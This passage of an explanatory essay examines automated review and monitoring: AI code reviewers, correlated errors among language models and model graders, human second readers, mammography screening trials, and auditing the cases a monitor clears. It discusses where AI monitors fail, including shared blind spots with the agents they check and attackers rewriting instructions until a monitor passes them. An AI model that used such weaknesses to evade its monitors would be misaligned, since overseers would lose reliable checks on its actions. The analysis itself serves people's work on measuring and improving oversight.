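Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right, takes 10 minutes to check and wastes another 20 minutes if it is wrong (the figures are invented). If missing the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes. If missing it would waste 5 minutes, the value is 4 − 10 − 4 = −10, and the reviewer should not post the comment. Posting only comments with a positive value is sensible for a tool that helps a human reviewer. If the tool replaces the human, a missed bug may do much more harm because nobody else is looking for it.

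At OpenAI, 46% of the automated reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to a change in the code, compared with 53% for pull requests by people. The reviewer also found a larger share of known problems in human-written code. Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so the reviewer could be missing the kinds of errors the model tends to make when writing code. Differences in the kind of work could also explain both results. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on code by Codex and by people. They also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figures. Their test of known problems has the same weakness as c-CRAB, because it includes only problems that people had already identified.

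Developers of open-source projects seem less receptive to advice from agents than from people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, because a developer may ignore a correct suggestion from a bot and accept a poor one from a senior colleague. Adopted suggestions from agents were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than those from people.

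Over 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects in the code or suggested improvements. People also asked what a change was for, commented on its tests and explained things to each other. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own. Review of one agent's code by another, which Monperrus wants to make the norm, was therefore very rare in these projects.

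Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied decision speed in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*. Decisions became faster in projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually or had moved quickly to agents. In the projects that moved quickly to agents, the average decision time fell by 4.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 10.4. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier language-model reviewers saw no significant change.

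Zhong and colleagues did not find that quality improved along with speed, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process rather than by bugs. At least one sign appeared in 69–76% of pull requests reviewed only by people and in 78–94% of those where AI took part. Most of the difference came from one sign, which appears when a single reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A tool that a project runs on every change will automatically trigger this sign, so the result is weak evidence that AI reviewers let more bugs through.

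Other studies have looked for the bugs themselves, mostly in code that agents wrote:

- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Authors of AI-assisted changes followed them with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than authors of other changes. But they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general and not to have had more to repair.
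- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that caused them and found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's. Agents may have received easier work, or reviewers may have examined their code more carefully.
- *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an analysis tool to check 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. Many introduced new quality problems, mostly poor structure, with fewer but often severe bugs. Its conclusion is that a successful merge does not reliably indicate good code.

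*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and suggests that the tool may draw people's attention to the easier problems. An organisation that counted review comments would record an improvement even if just as many serious bugs got through.

### Correlated errors

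Adding a second automated reviewer can reduce a high miss rate, but only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

Suppose each of them misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the cases in between follow this formula:

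share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here *m* is the miss rate and *r* is the correlation between the reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same error 4% + 8% = 12% of the time, three times the 4% a team would expect if it assumed independence.

Kim and colleagues measured how similar language models' errors are, using answers from 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did accurate models from different companies.

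The researchers also let one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor that shares a coding agent's misunderstanding would approve the faulty code for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

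similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 84% of the time, their agreement exceeds that level by 0.16 out of a possible 0.32, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

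Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend. They also found that models used as graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after allowing for accuracy. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

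Both studies measured shared errors with multiple-choice questions, where a tempting wrong answer may mislead people as well as models. Later work has found the same problem in other tasks.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models acting as graders supplied about as much evidence as 2.2 independent graders would have. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten graders are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different families reduced the overlap in some tests but did not remove it.

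Voting can even be less accurate than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A monitoring system could use this by blocking an output whenever any model objects, but it would also block outputs because of every model's false alarms.

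Pooling objections raised the number of planted errors that Litvak's systems caught from 71 to 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, and the best single system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so anyone checking the pooled comments would have had a lot to read. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a smaller gain. Reviews by two different models caught 56.7% of errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the first model. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

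### People as the second reviewer

A person may be a more independent second reviewer than another model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images presented as legal evidence were synthetic. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66–0.84 between them. The correlation between people and each model was 0.26–0.34.

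The table shows the formula's results for two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors, using the midpoints of those ranges. It is only an illustration, because the study measured all mistakes, not just misses.

| Second reviewer | Correlation with the first | Missed by both, out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 40 |
| A person | 0.30 | 88 |
| Another model | 0.75 | 160 |
| An identical model | 1 | 200 |

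On these assumptions, a person is clearly the better addition, but the advantage depends on the person missing only 20% of errors. The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of dangerous commands. Even if such a reviewer's mistakes were completely independent of the first monitor's, about 172 errors in 1,000 would get past both, slightly more than with a second model.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar evidence from medicine. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' than the models' errors differed from each other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that each hospital measure how much these errors overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model.

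Reviewers can also easily lose their independence when they see another answer first. The same paper describes an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. People are also influenced by a model's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a clinician or a model should therefore collect both answers before sharing either.

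Experts do not always agree enough to provide a clear standard for judging an AI grader. Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to classify 60 comments by an automated reviewer as finding the known bug, making another valid suggestion or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 71.7% of them, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. A statistical test supported using the model in place of an individual expert once the researchers allowed for the cost of experts' time. This is reasonable support for using a model to score thousands of comments, but weaker support for letting one make the final decision, because a grader can agree with experts fairly often and still get a certain kind of case wrong every time.

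People may also lose their advantage as the work becomes harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents is likely to contain systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, partly because agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. This is a prediction, but the same pressure on reviewers led software teams to automate review.

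## What medical screening shows about removing a human reader

Breast-cancer screening comes much closer to allowing a comparison of people and software on the same complete set of errors, which neither code-review benchmark could provide. Hospitals know how well radiologists read scans, researchers can randomly assign women to different ways of having their scans read, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found within a couple of years.

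### Why screening is easier to measure

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, mainly has to decide whether anything looks suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images to interpret each week and no sign of cancer in most of them. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each examination, which sets a human standard for any new arrangement to match.

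Recalled women have further scans and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy, so false alarms are soon found. Misses take longer to find because women whom the radiologists clear have no biopsy. If a doctor diagnoses breast cancer in one of these women before her next scheduled screening, it counts as an interval cancer. Researchers can find these cases in a cancer registry whether or not anyone suspected a mistake.

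An interval cancer doesn't always mean that a radiologist made a mistake. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in 37 (31%). The other 82 showed nothing suspicious even in hindsight. A radiologist may also overlook a slow-growing tumour that stays hidden until the next screening, so it never becomes an interval cancer. The number of interval cancers is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of reading than for calculating the exact miss rate of either. If women are assigned to groups at random, both groups should have about the same number of tumours that nobody could have seen.

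### How MASAI assigned radiologists

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is a randomised trial led by Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happened in the other group:

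1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before they switched the marks on.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and could first refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

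Only 7.2% of examinations received a score of 10, so more than nine in ten had one human reader instead of two. Every examination had at least one. Jessie Gommers, first author of the final results, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI" (*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

### What MASAI found

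The first four rows come from Hernström and colleagues, and the interval cancers from the final results, which appeared in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
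| Interval cancers in the next two years | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers did not time the readings, so the study does not show how much time radiologists saved.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the last row as 12% fewer interval cancers. The two groups did differ by that much, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers wanted to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside it. MASAI is therefore good evidence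 that removing most of the second readings did no great harm, but only weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

The final results also include sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. The miss rates were therefore 19.5% and 26.2%.

However, screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra ones were probably not about to cause symptoms. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment, but they still count as successes when sensitivity is calculated.

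The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the early growths most likely to stay harmless. The AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of up to 20 millimetres than the control group, and 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6. But the largest increase by grade was in the least aggressive invasive cancers, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group. The next round of screening should help to show whether the extra cancers were found early or would have stayed harmless, since cancers found early should be missing from that round. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

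The trial also tested several changes at once, so its results do not separate the effect of dropping a reader from the effect of helping the remaining one. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, which would be about 23 in a group of this size. The scores and marks presumably more than made up for that loss, so a hospital that dropped the second reader and gave the first one no help could not expect MASAI's results.

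Not every hospital that copied the whole procedure could expect the same results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist who was not involved in the trial, points out that it took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone.

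### Replacing a reader

In MASAI the software decided how many radiologists read each examination, while in ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, it was one of the readers. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit read each woman's mammograms without seeing one another's verdicts. The study covered 55,581 women. If any of the three readers judged an examination abnormal, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's findings in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman.

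Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent on for discussion:

| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227 of the 269 cancers. The AI alone flagged another 19, and one or both radiologists flagged the remaining 23, which the AI missed. Replacing the second radiologist with AI gains the 19 but loses 8 that only the second radiologist flagged, a net gain of 11. Replacing both radiologists gains the same 19 but loses all 23, a net loss of 4.

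AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists. According to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023), AI alone led to 55% fewer recalls of healthy women, while one radiologist with AI led to 6% fewer. A health service could reasonably accept finding four fewer cancers among 55,581 women in exchange for so many fewer false alarms, particularly if it is short of radiologists.

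The name "AI alone" is misleading because two radiologists would still have discussed every examination the software flagged. Only the women it cleared would have had no radiologist look at their images. The lower number of false alarms depends partly on the radiologists' discussion. Fredrik Strand, who led the study, said a radiologist must still make the judgment before anyone is recalled. The hospital chose a more cautious arrangement and has used one radiologist with AI since June 2023.

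ScreenTrustCAD also cannot measure how many cancers all three readers missed, because Dembrower and colleagues followed up only women whom at least one reader had flagged and so had no interval cancers to count. They could show that one combination of readers found more cancers than another, but not what share of all cancers any combination missed. The study excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. Lunit paid part of the study's costs.

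The outcome of such a swap also depends on which reader the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated the swap in a programme where the second readers were more experienced than the first and found more cancers. Replacing the second reader was expected to result in fewer detected cancers than replacing the first. A hospital that keeps its least experienced radiologist alongside the software may not get Stockholm's results.

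### What each of them misses

People and software also had different strengths in a larger comparison. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* looked back at 2,041 cancers and set the AI to flag as many of them as the first radiologist had, 1,301. The AI flagged 100 more of the interval cancers than the radiologist did (139 versus 39) and 100 fewer of the cancers found at screening (1,162 versus 1,262).

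Part of this contrast comes from how the cases were sorted. Cancers found at screening are by definition the ones radiologists caught, and interval cancers are the ones they did not catch, so the comparison favours radiologists in the first group and the AI in the second. The two code-review benchmarks have the same flaw. Still, 100 additional interval cancers is a large number, and the women had all received a normal result. It is less certain that the AI's flags would have helped them, because a radiologist would still have had to agree with the software.

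Upgrading screening software can make it better at recognising the cancers radiologists already find without helping it catch more of those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of one commercial system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result.

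In MASAI, screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group, 31 compared with 40, although it found more of nearly every other type. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. The difference may be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite another study that does not support the idea that AI gives these cancers low scores. A programme that relied on AI would still have good reason to count lobular cancers separately.

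Radiologists also contributed by rejecting the software's warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women in MASAI's highest-risk category. In the trial's interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, the software put 490 examinations in that category. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. If the software had recalled all 490, total recalls would have risen by about a third. Some of the extra women may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but probably most did not.

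### Clearing images that nobody reads

The same interim analysis allows a rough estimate of what would happen if software cleared the safest-looking mammograms by itself. Examinations scored 1 to 7 made up 76% of the AI group's total. Radiologists found six cancers among these 30,464 examinations, or about one in 5,000. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would read for roughly 100 hours to find each cancer, compared with about four hours for examinations scored 8 or 9.

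If nobody had read the low-scoring examinations and the six cancers in them had gone undetected, screening would have detected 238 cancers in the AI group instead of 244, compared with 203 in the control group. Radiologists would have done about 80% fewer readings than in the control group. On these figures, having a person read the low-scoring examinations adds very little, and the time might do more good elsewhere.

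But six may be too low a count. The radiologists knew these images had low scores, and the trial's designers intended this to make them less inclined to recall anyone. A radiologist who expected to find cancer might have found more. Some recalls also relied on information that was not in the image. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 9, a quarter of the recalls were because of symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. Software that cleared images without a radiologist would need some way to send those women to a person.

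Some software reports on a chest X-ray by itself when it rates the image as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. This is review by exception, but the task is harder than in breast screening because the software has to rule out many unrelated problems, such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or an early tumour. Patients also have chest X-rays for many different reasons and at no fixed interval. A missed tumour may be found years later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the earlier report. A low miss rate in a test of stored images would therefore be weaker evidence about performance in a working hospital than MASAI's interval cancers are.

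Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, has gone without a specialist reader for longer. Early treatment can save a patient's sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in its trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% (a miss rate of 12.8%) and a specificity of 90.7% (a false-alarm rate of 9.3%).

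Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients (an invented figure) at a clinic have the disease. At the trial's error rates, the system would catch 87 of them, miss 13 and wrongly refer 84 healthy people. A specialist would soon correct the false alarms. The 13 would go home believing their eyes were healthy, and might not learn otherwise until their next examination or until their sight got worse. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened to them without the software. A patient who would have seen a specialist may be worse off, but one who would have had no eye examination is probably better off.

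These rates come from a trial, and a clinic's rates may be quite different. Its staff may take poorer photographs, or its patients may be older or have other eye diseases. Software can perform poorly in routine use. When outside researchers tested a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, its AUROC was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The retinal system may not do as badly, because reading a photograph is a more stable task than predicting sepsis. But a clinic can measure its miss rate only if a specialist examines some of the patients the software cleared, and the system is meant to make that examination unnecessary.

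### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI could also make clinicians worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI that marks possible growths on the screen raises the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which the rate rose, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. The 2025 study compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors had begun to use AI routinely. The detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

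Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so other changes between the two periods could explain some or all of the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once a clinic has AI, its staff may also skip it mainly in certain kinds of examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the finding as a signal for further research and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Even if AI use caused the drop, the cause could be a habit of waiting for the software's prompt, which a doctor might lose after a few weeks without the software.

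MASAI could not have detected a similar loss. Before each session, its radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they worked without AI in about half of their sessions. Bainbridge recommended much the same kind of regular practice for operators of automated plants. Radiologists lose that practice if their hospital adopts the AI procedure for every woman. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

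A gradual loss of skill would matter most in review by exception, where people see few ordinary cases. It would also make the software look better in later comparisons with people. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends measuring clinicians both with and without AI, which a hospital could do by switching the AI off for an occasional session.

### What other decisions lack

Few other organisations could run a trial like MASAI. No registry later records which loans or benefits were wrongly refused. Faulty code is more like an interval cancer, because it may cause an incident that engineers can trace back to the change. But there is no fixed period after which they can count all the faults that were missed.

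A biopsy can usually settle whether a radiologist was right, but no such test exists for whether an AI agent had permission to run a command or whether a bank should excuse missed payments.

Medical screening changes slowly enough for researchers to wait years for trial results. MASAI used one version of its software throughout, and its final results came out three years after the last woman enrolled. But Anthropic altered auto mode within months of the benchmark that tested it, and nobody would still be using a coding monitor by the end of a three-year trial. Attackers can also rewrite their instructions until a monitor lets them through, whereas a tumour does not adapt to the software that reads the image.

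Finally, a screening radiologist's main job is to catch errors, which is only one of a reviewer's jobs. A loan applicant, for example, also needs a hearing. A woman being screened may mention a lump, but she does not have to persuade the radiologist of anything, and she can ask for more tests if she doubts the result.

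## Estimating missed errors after people stop reviewing

When a monitor clears a case and no person reviews it, nobody records whether the monitor was right. Breast-screening programmes eventually learn of some misses because interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, appear in a registry. A benefits agency or a software team may have records only for the cases its monitor flagged, which include none of the monitor's misses.

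### Missing labels

To calculate a miss rate, an organisation needs labels, reliable records of which outputs were harmful or wrong. Under review by exception, it gets them only for flagged cases. Researchers call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases are labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links them to verification bias, a problem medical researchers have studied since the 1980s.

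The PSA blood test for prostate cancer is the standard example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when a man's PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. Researchers who count only biopsied men will overestimate the share of cancers the test finds. Similarly, according to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, AI models that assess thyroid nodules probably look better than they are when researchers train and test them only on patients who had surgery.

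Public agencies face a similar gap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where the agency sees an outcome only if its staff decide to follow up a call. The agency cannot safely infer the missing outcomes from calls that look similar on file because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, the person who made the decision may have known something that was never recorded.

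Collecting more labels for flagged cases does not help estimate how many errors were missed among cleared cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this with a simple argument. Two agencies could have identical flagged cases, even if every cleared case is harmless at one and harmful at the other. Staff who check only flagged cases would see the same evidence at both. Without further assumptions, they cannot rule out that every cleared case is harmful, however many flagged cases they check.

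Checking only flagged cases can also make a weak system look strong. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used the public moderation log of the social network Bluesky to evaluate its moderation service. They checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Then they read 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which the service had labelled only 6. The service therefore missed about 78% of the harmful posts, although with so few in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 91%.

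Software applies some of Bluesky's labels, such as those for sexual images, and people apply most of the others, such as those for threats and rudeness. The service had caught 6 of the 10 harmful posts that fell under the software-applied labels and none of the 17 other harmful posts. Moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported, so they could not catch the rest. The researchers read each post without the surrounding conversation and often disagreed with the service about what was rude, so some of the 17 are debatable.

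### A hundred thousand decisions

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are harmful. People review every decision, catch 60% of the harmful ones and miss the other 400.

The agency then introduces a monitor that catches 85% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. It flags 850 harmful decisions and 1,980 acceptable ones, or 2,830 in total. People review only the flagged decisions and stop 680 of the 850 harmful ones (80%). In total, 320 harmful decisions get through, 150 because the monitor cleared them and 170 because a person approved them despite the flag.

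| Arrangement | Decisions people read | Harmful decisions stopped | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything and catch 60% | 100,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Monitor catches 85%, people catch 80% of those | 2,830 | 680 | 320 |
| Monitor catches 70%, people catch 80% of those | 2,680 | 560 | 440 |
| Monitor catches 85%, people catch 60% of those | 2,830 | 510 | 490 |

The new arrangement is better than the old one only if the product of the two catch rates is above 60%. If the reviewers catch 80%, the monitor has to catch more than 75%. If the monitor catches 85%, the reviewers have to catch more than about 71%.

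Reviewers may do better with flagged cases, since there are far fewer to read and 30% of them are harmful instead of 1%. But 70% of flags are still false alarms, and reviewers may start to dismiss them. In the last row, reviewers perform exactly as well as they did before the agency used a monitor, and the agency misses 90 more harmful decisions than it did then.

The agency could not tell from its own records which row described its situation. In the second row, staff find 680 harmful decisions, all flagged by the monitor. A manager who calculated the monitor's catch rate from these would get 100%. The weaker monitor in the third row would also score 100%, and it would appear cheaper because it sends people fewer cases.

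### Auditing the cleared cases

To find out what the monitor missed, someone has to read some of the 97,170 decisions it cleared. Suppose the agency draws an audit sample of 1,000 at random, and the auditor finds nothing harmful. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of cleared decisions were harmful, the chance of a clean sample of *n* would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. It is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 decisions the bound is 0.3%, so the agency can be 95% confident that no more than about 290 of the 97,170 were harmful decisions that got past the monitor.

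That is not quite enough to justify the change. If the monitor had missed 290 errors and caught 850, its catch rate would be just under the 75% it needs. So even if an audit of 1,000 decisions finds no errors, the agency may have been slightly better off when people read everything.

A clean audit is also unlikely. If the monitor cleared 150 harmful decisions, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them only about 21% of the time. If the auditor finds one, the upper bound rises to about 460, and if she finds two, to about 610. An audit of 5,000 would find about eight on average. Finding eight would give an estimated total of about 155, with an upper bound of about 280. Even with an audit of that size, people would read fewer than 8,000 decisions instead of 100,000.

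Random audits are much less practical for rare disasters. To rule out 100 or more misses among the cleared decisions, the agency would need to audit about 2,900 of them and find no misses. To rule out 10 or more, it would need to audit about 25,000 with the same result. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method can do substantially better without further assumptions, even if auditors use what they have already found to choose each case.

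*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. A language model classified conversations between software developers as toxic or not, and a second check flagged labels that looked doubtful. People then examined conversations that the second check had not flagged and found wrong labels in 0.105% of them. In three of the four toxic conversations that the model had labeled non-toxic, developers had disagreed over a problem or proposed change that was closed without a resolution. A team could use this pattern, which a miss rate alone would not reveal, to improve its monitor.

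### Auditors who miss errors

These bounds all assume that the auditor recognises every harmful decision she reads. If she may miss some, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the agency can divide the upper bound by her lowest plausible catch rate. The bound of 290 becomes about 360 if that rate is 80%, and about 480 if it is 60%, the rate at which people caught errors when they reviewed everything.

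The catch rate has to apply to cases that the monitor cleared, which may be harder than average because the auditor's errors are correlated with the monitor's. In Anthropic's study, for example, testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had missed. An auditor with that rate could read 1,000 decisions and find nothing even if about 5,600 of all the decisions the monitor cleared were harmful.

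Harmful decisions are even rarer here than in ordinary review, at about one in 650 cleared decisions, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* warns that radiologists who read mostly normal images may stop looking too early.

An audit should therefore be more thorough than the review it replaces. Because it covers few cases, an agency can have two people judge each one separately, or collect evidence that was not in the file, such as a refused applicant's payslip.

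### Costs, risk-weighted samples and planted cases

A count of misses ignores their severity, so an agency can weight each kind of miss by an estimate of the harm it does, and spend more of its audit on decisions where a mistake would be most harmful. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the allocation of reviewers' time should also depend on whether their intervention can still help. Checking a payment that can no longer be recovered may improve the monitor but will not undo the harm.

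A large random sample can also contain very few people from a group that matters. Suppose 2% of claimants have an unusual work history. A random audit of 1,000 claimants will include about 20 of them, and even if all 20 decisions are sound, the error rate for the group could still be as high as 14%. *ProxyGuard* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how many people to sample from such a group, but finding 500 members of a group that makes up 2% of the records may mean screening about 25,000 records.

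Risk-weighted sampling applies the same idea to the monitor's scores. Suppose 7,170 of the cleared decisions scored just below the threshold for a flag, and these contain 120 of the 150 misses. A simple random sample of 1,000 cleared decisions would find one or two misses. If the agency instead sampled 500 from the near-threshold group and 500 from the other 90,000, it would find about eight, almost all near the threshold. To estimate the total, it would count each miss found near the threshold as about 14 misses and each miss found elsewhere as 180, because each sampled decision represents that many decisions in its group.

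This method finds more errors to learn from, but it gives a weaker bound on errors missed in the low-scoring group. If an audit of only 500 decisions from that group finds no errors, the group could still contain up to about 540. A simple random sample of 1,000 with no errors would limit the total across all cleared decisions to about 290. An agency that audited only decisions near the threshold would have no bound on errors missed in the low-scoring group.

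Singh and colleagues used a targeted sample to study Bluesky's automated labels. For each of 336 labelled images, they found the most similar unlabelled post. They then ran Bluesky's published rules on these posts, and the rules flagged 47. The researchers judged 36 of the remaining 289 to be harmful, which is 10.7% of all 336 similar posts, compared with 2.7% of random posts. For 22 of the 36, the image classifier's score was close to the threshold, so a lower threshold might have caught them. For the other 14, none of the scores used by the rules came close, but scores the rules ignored were high.

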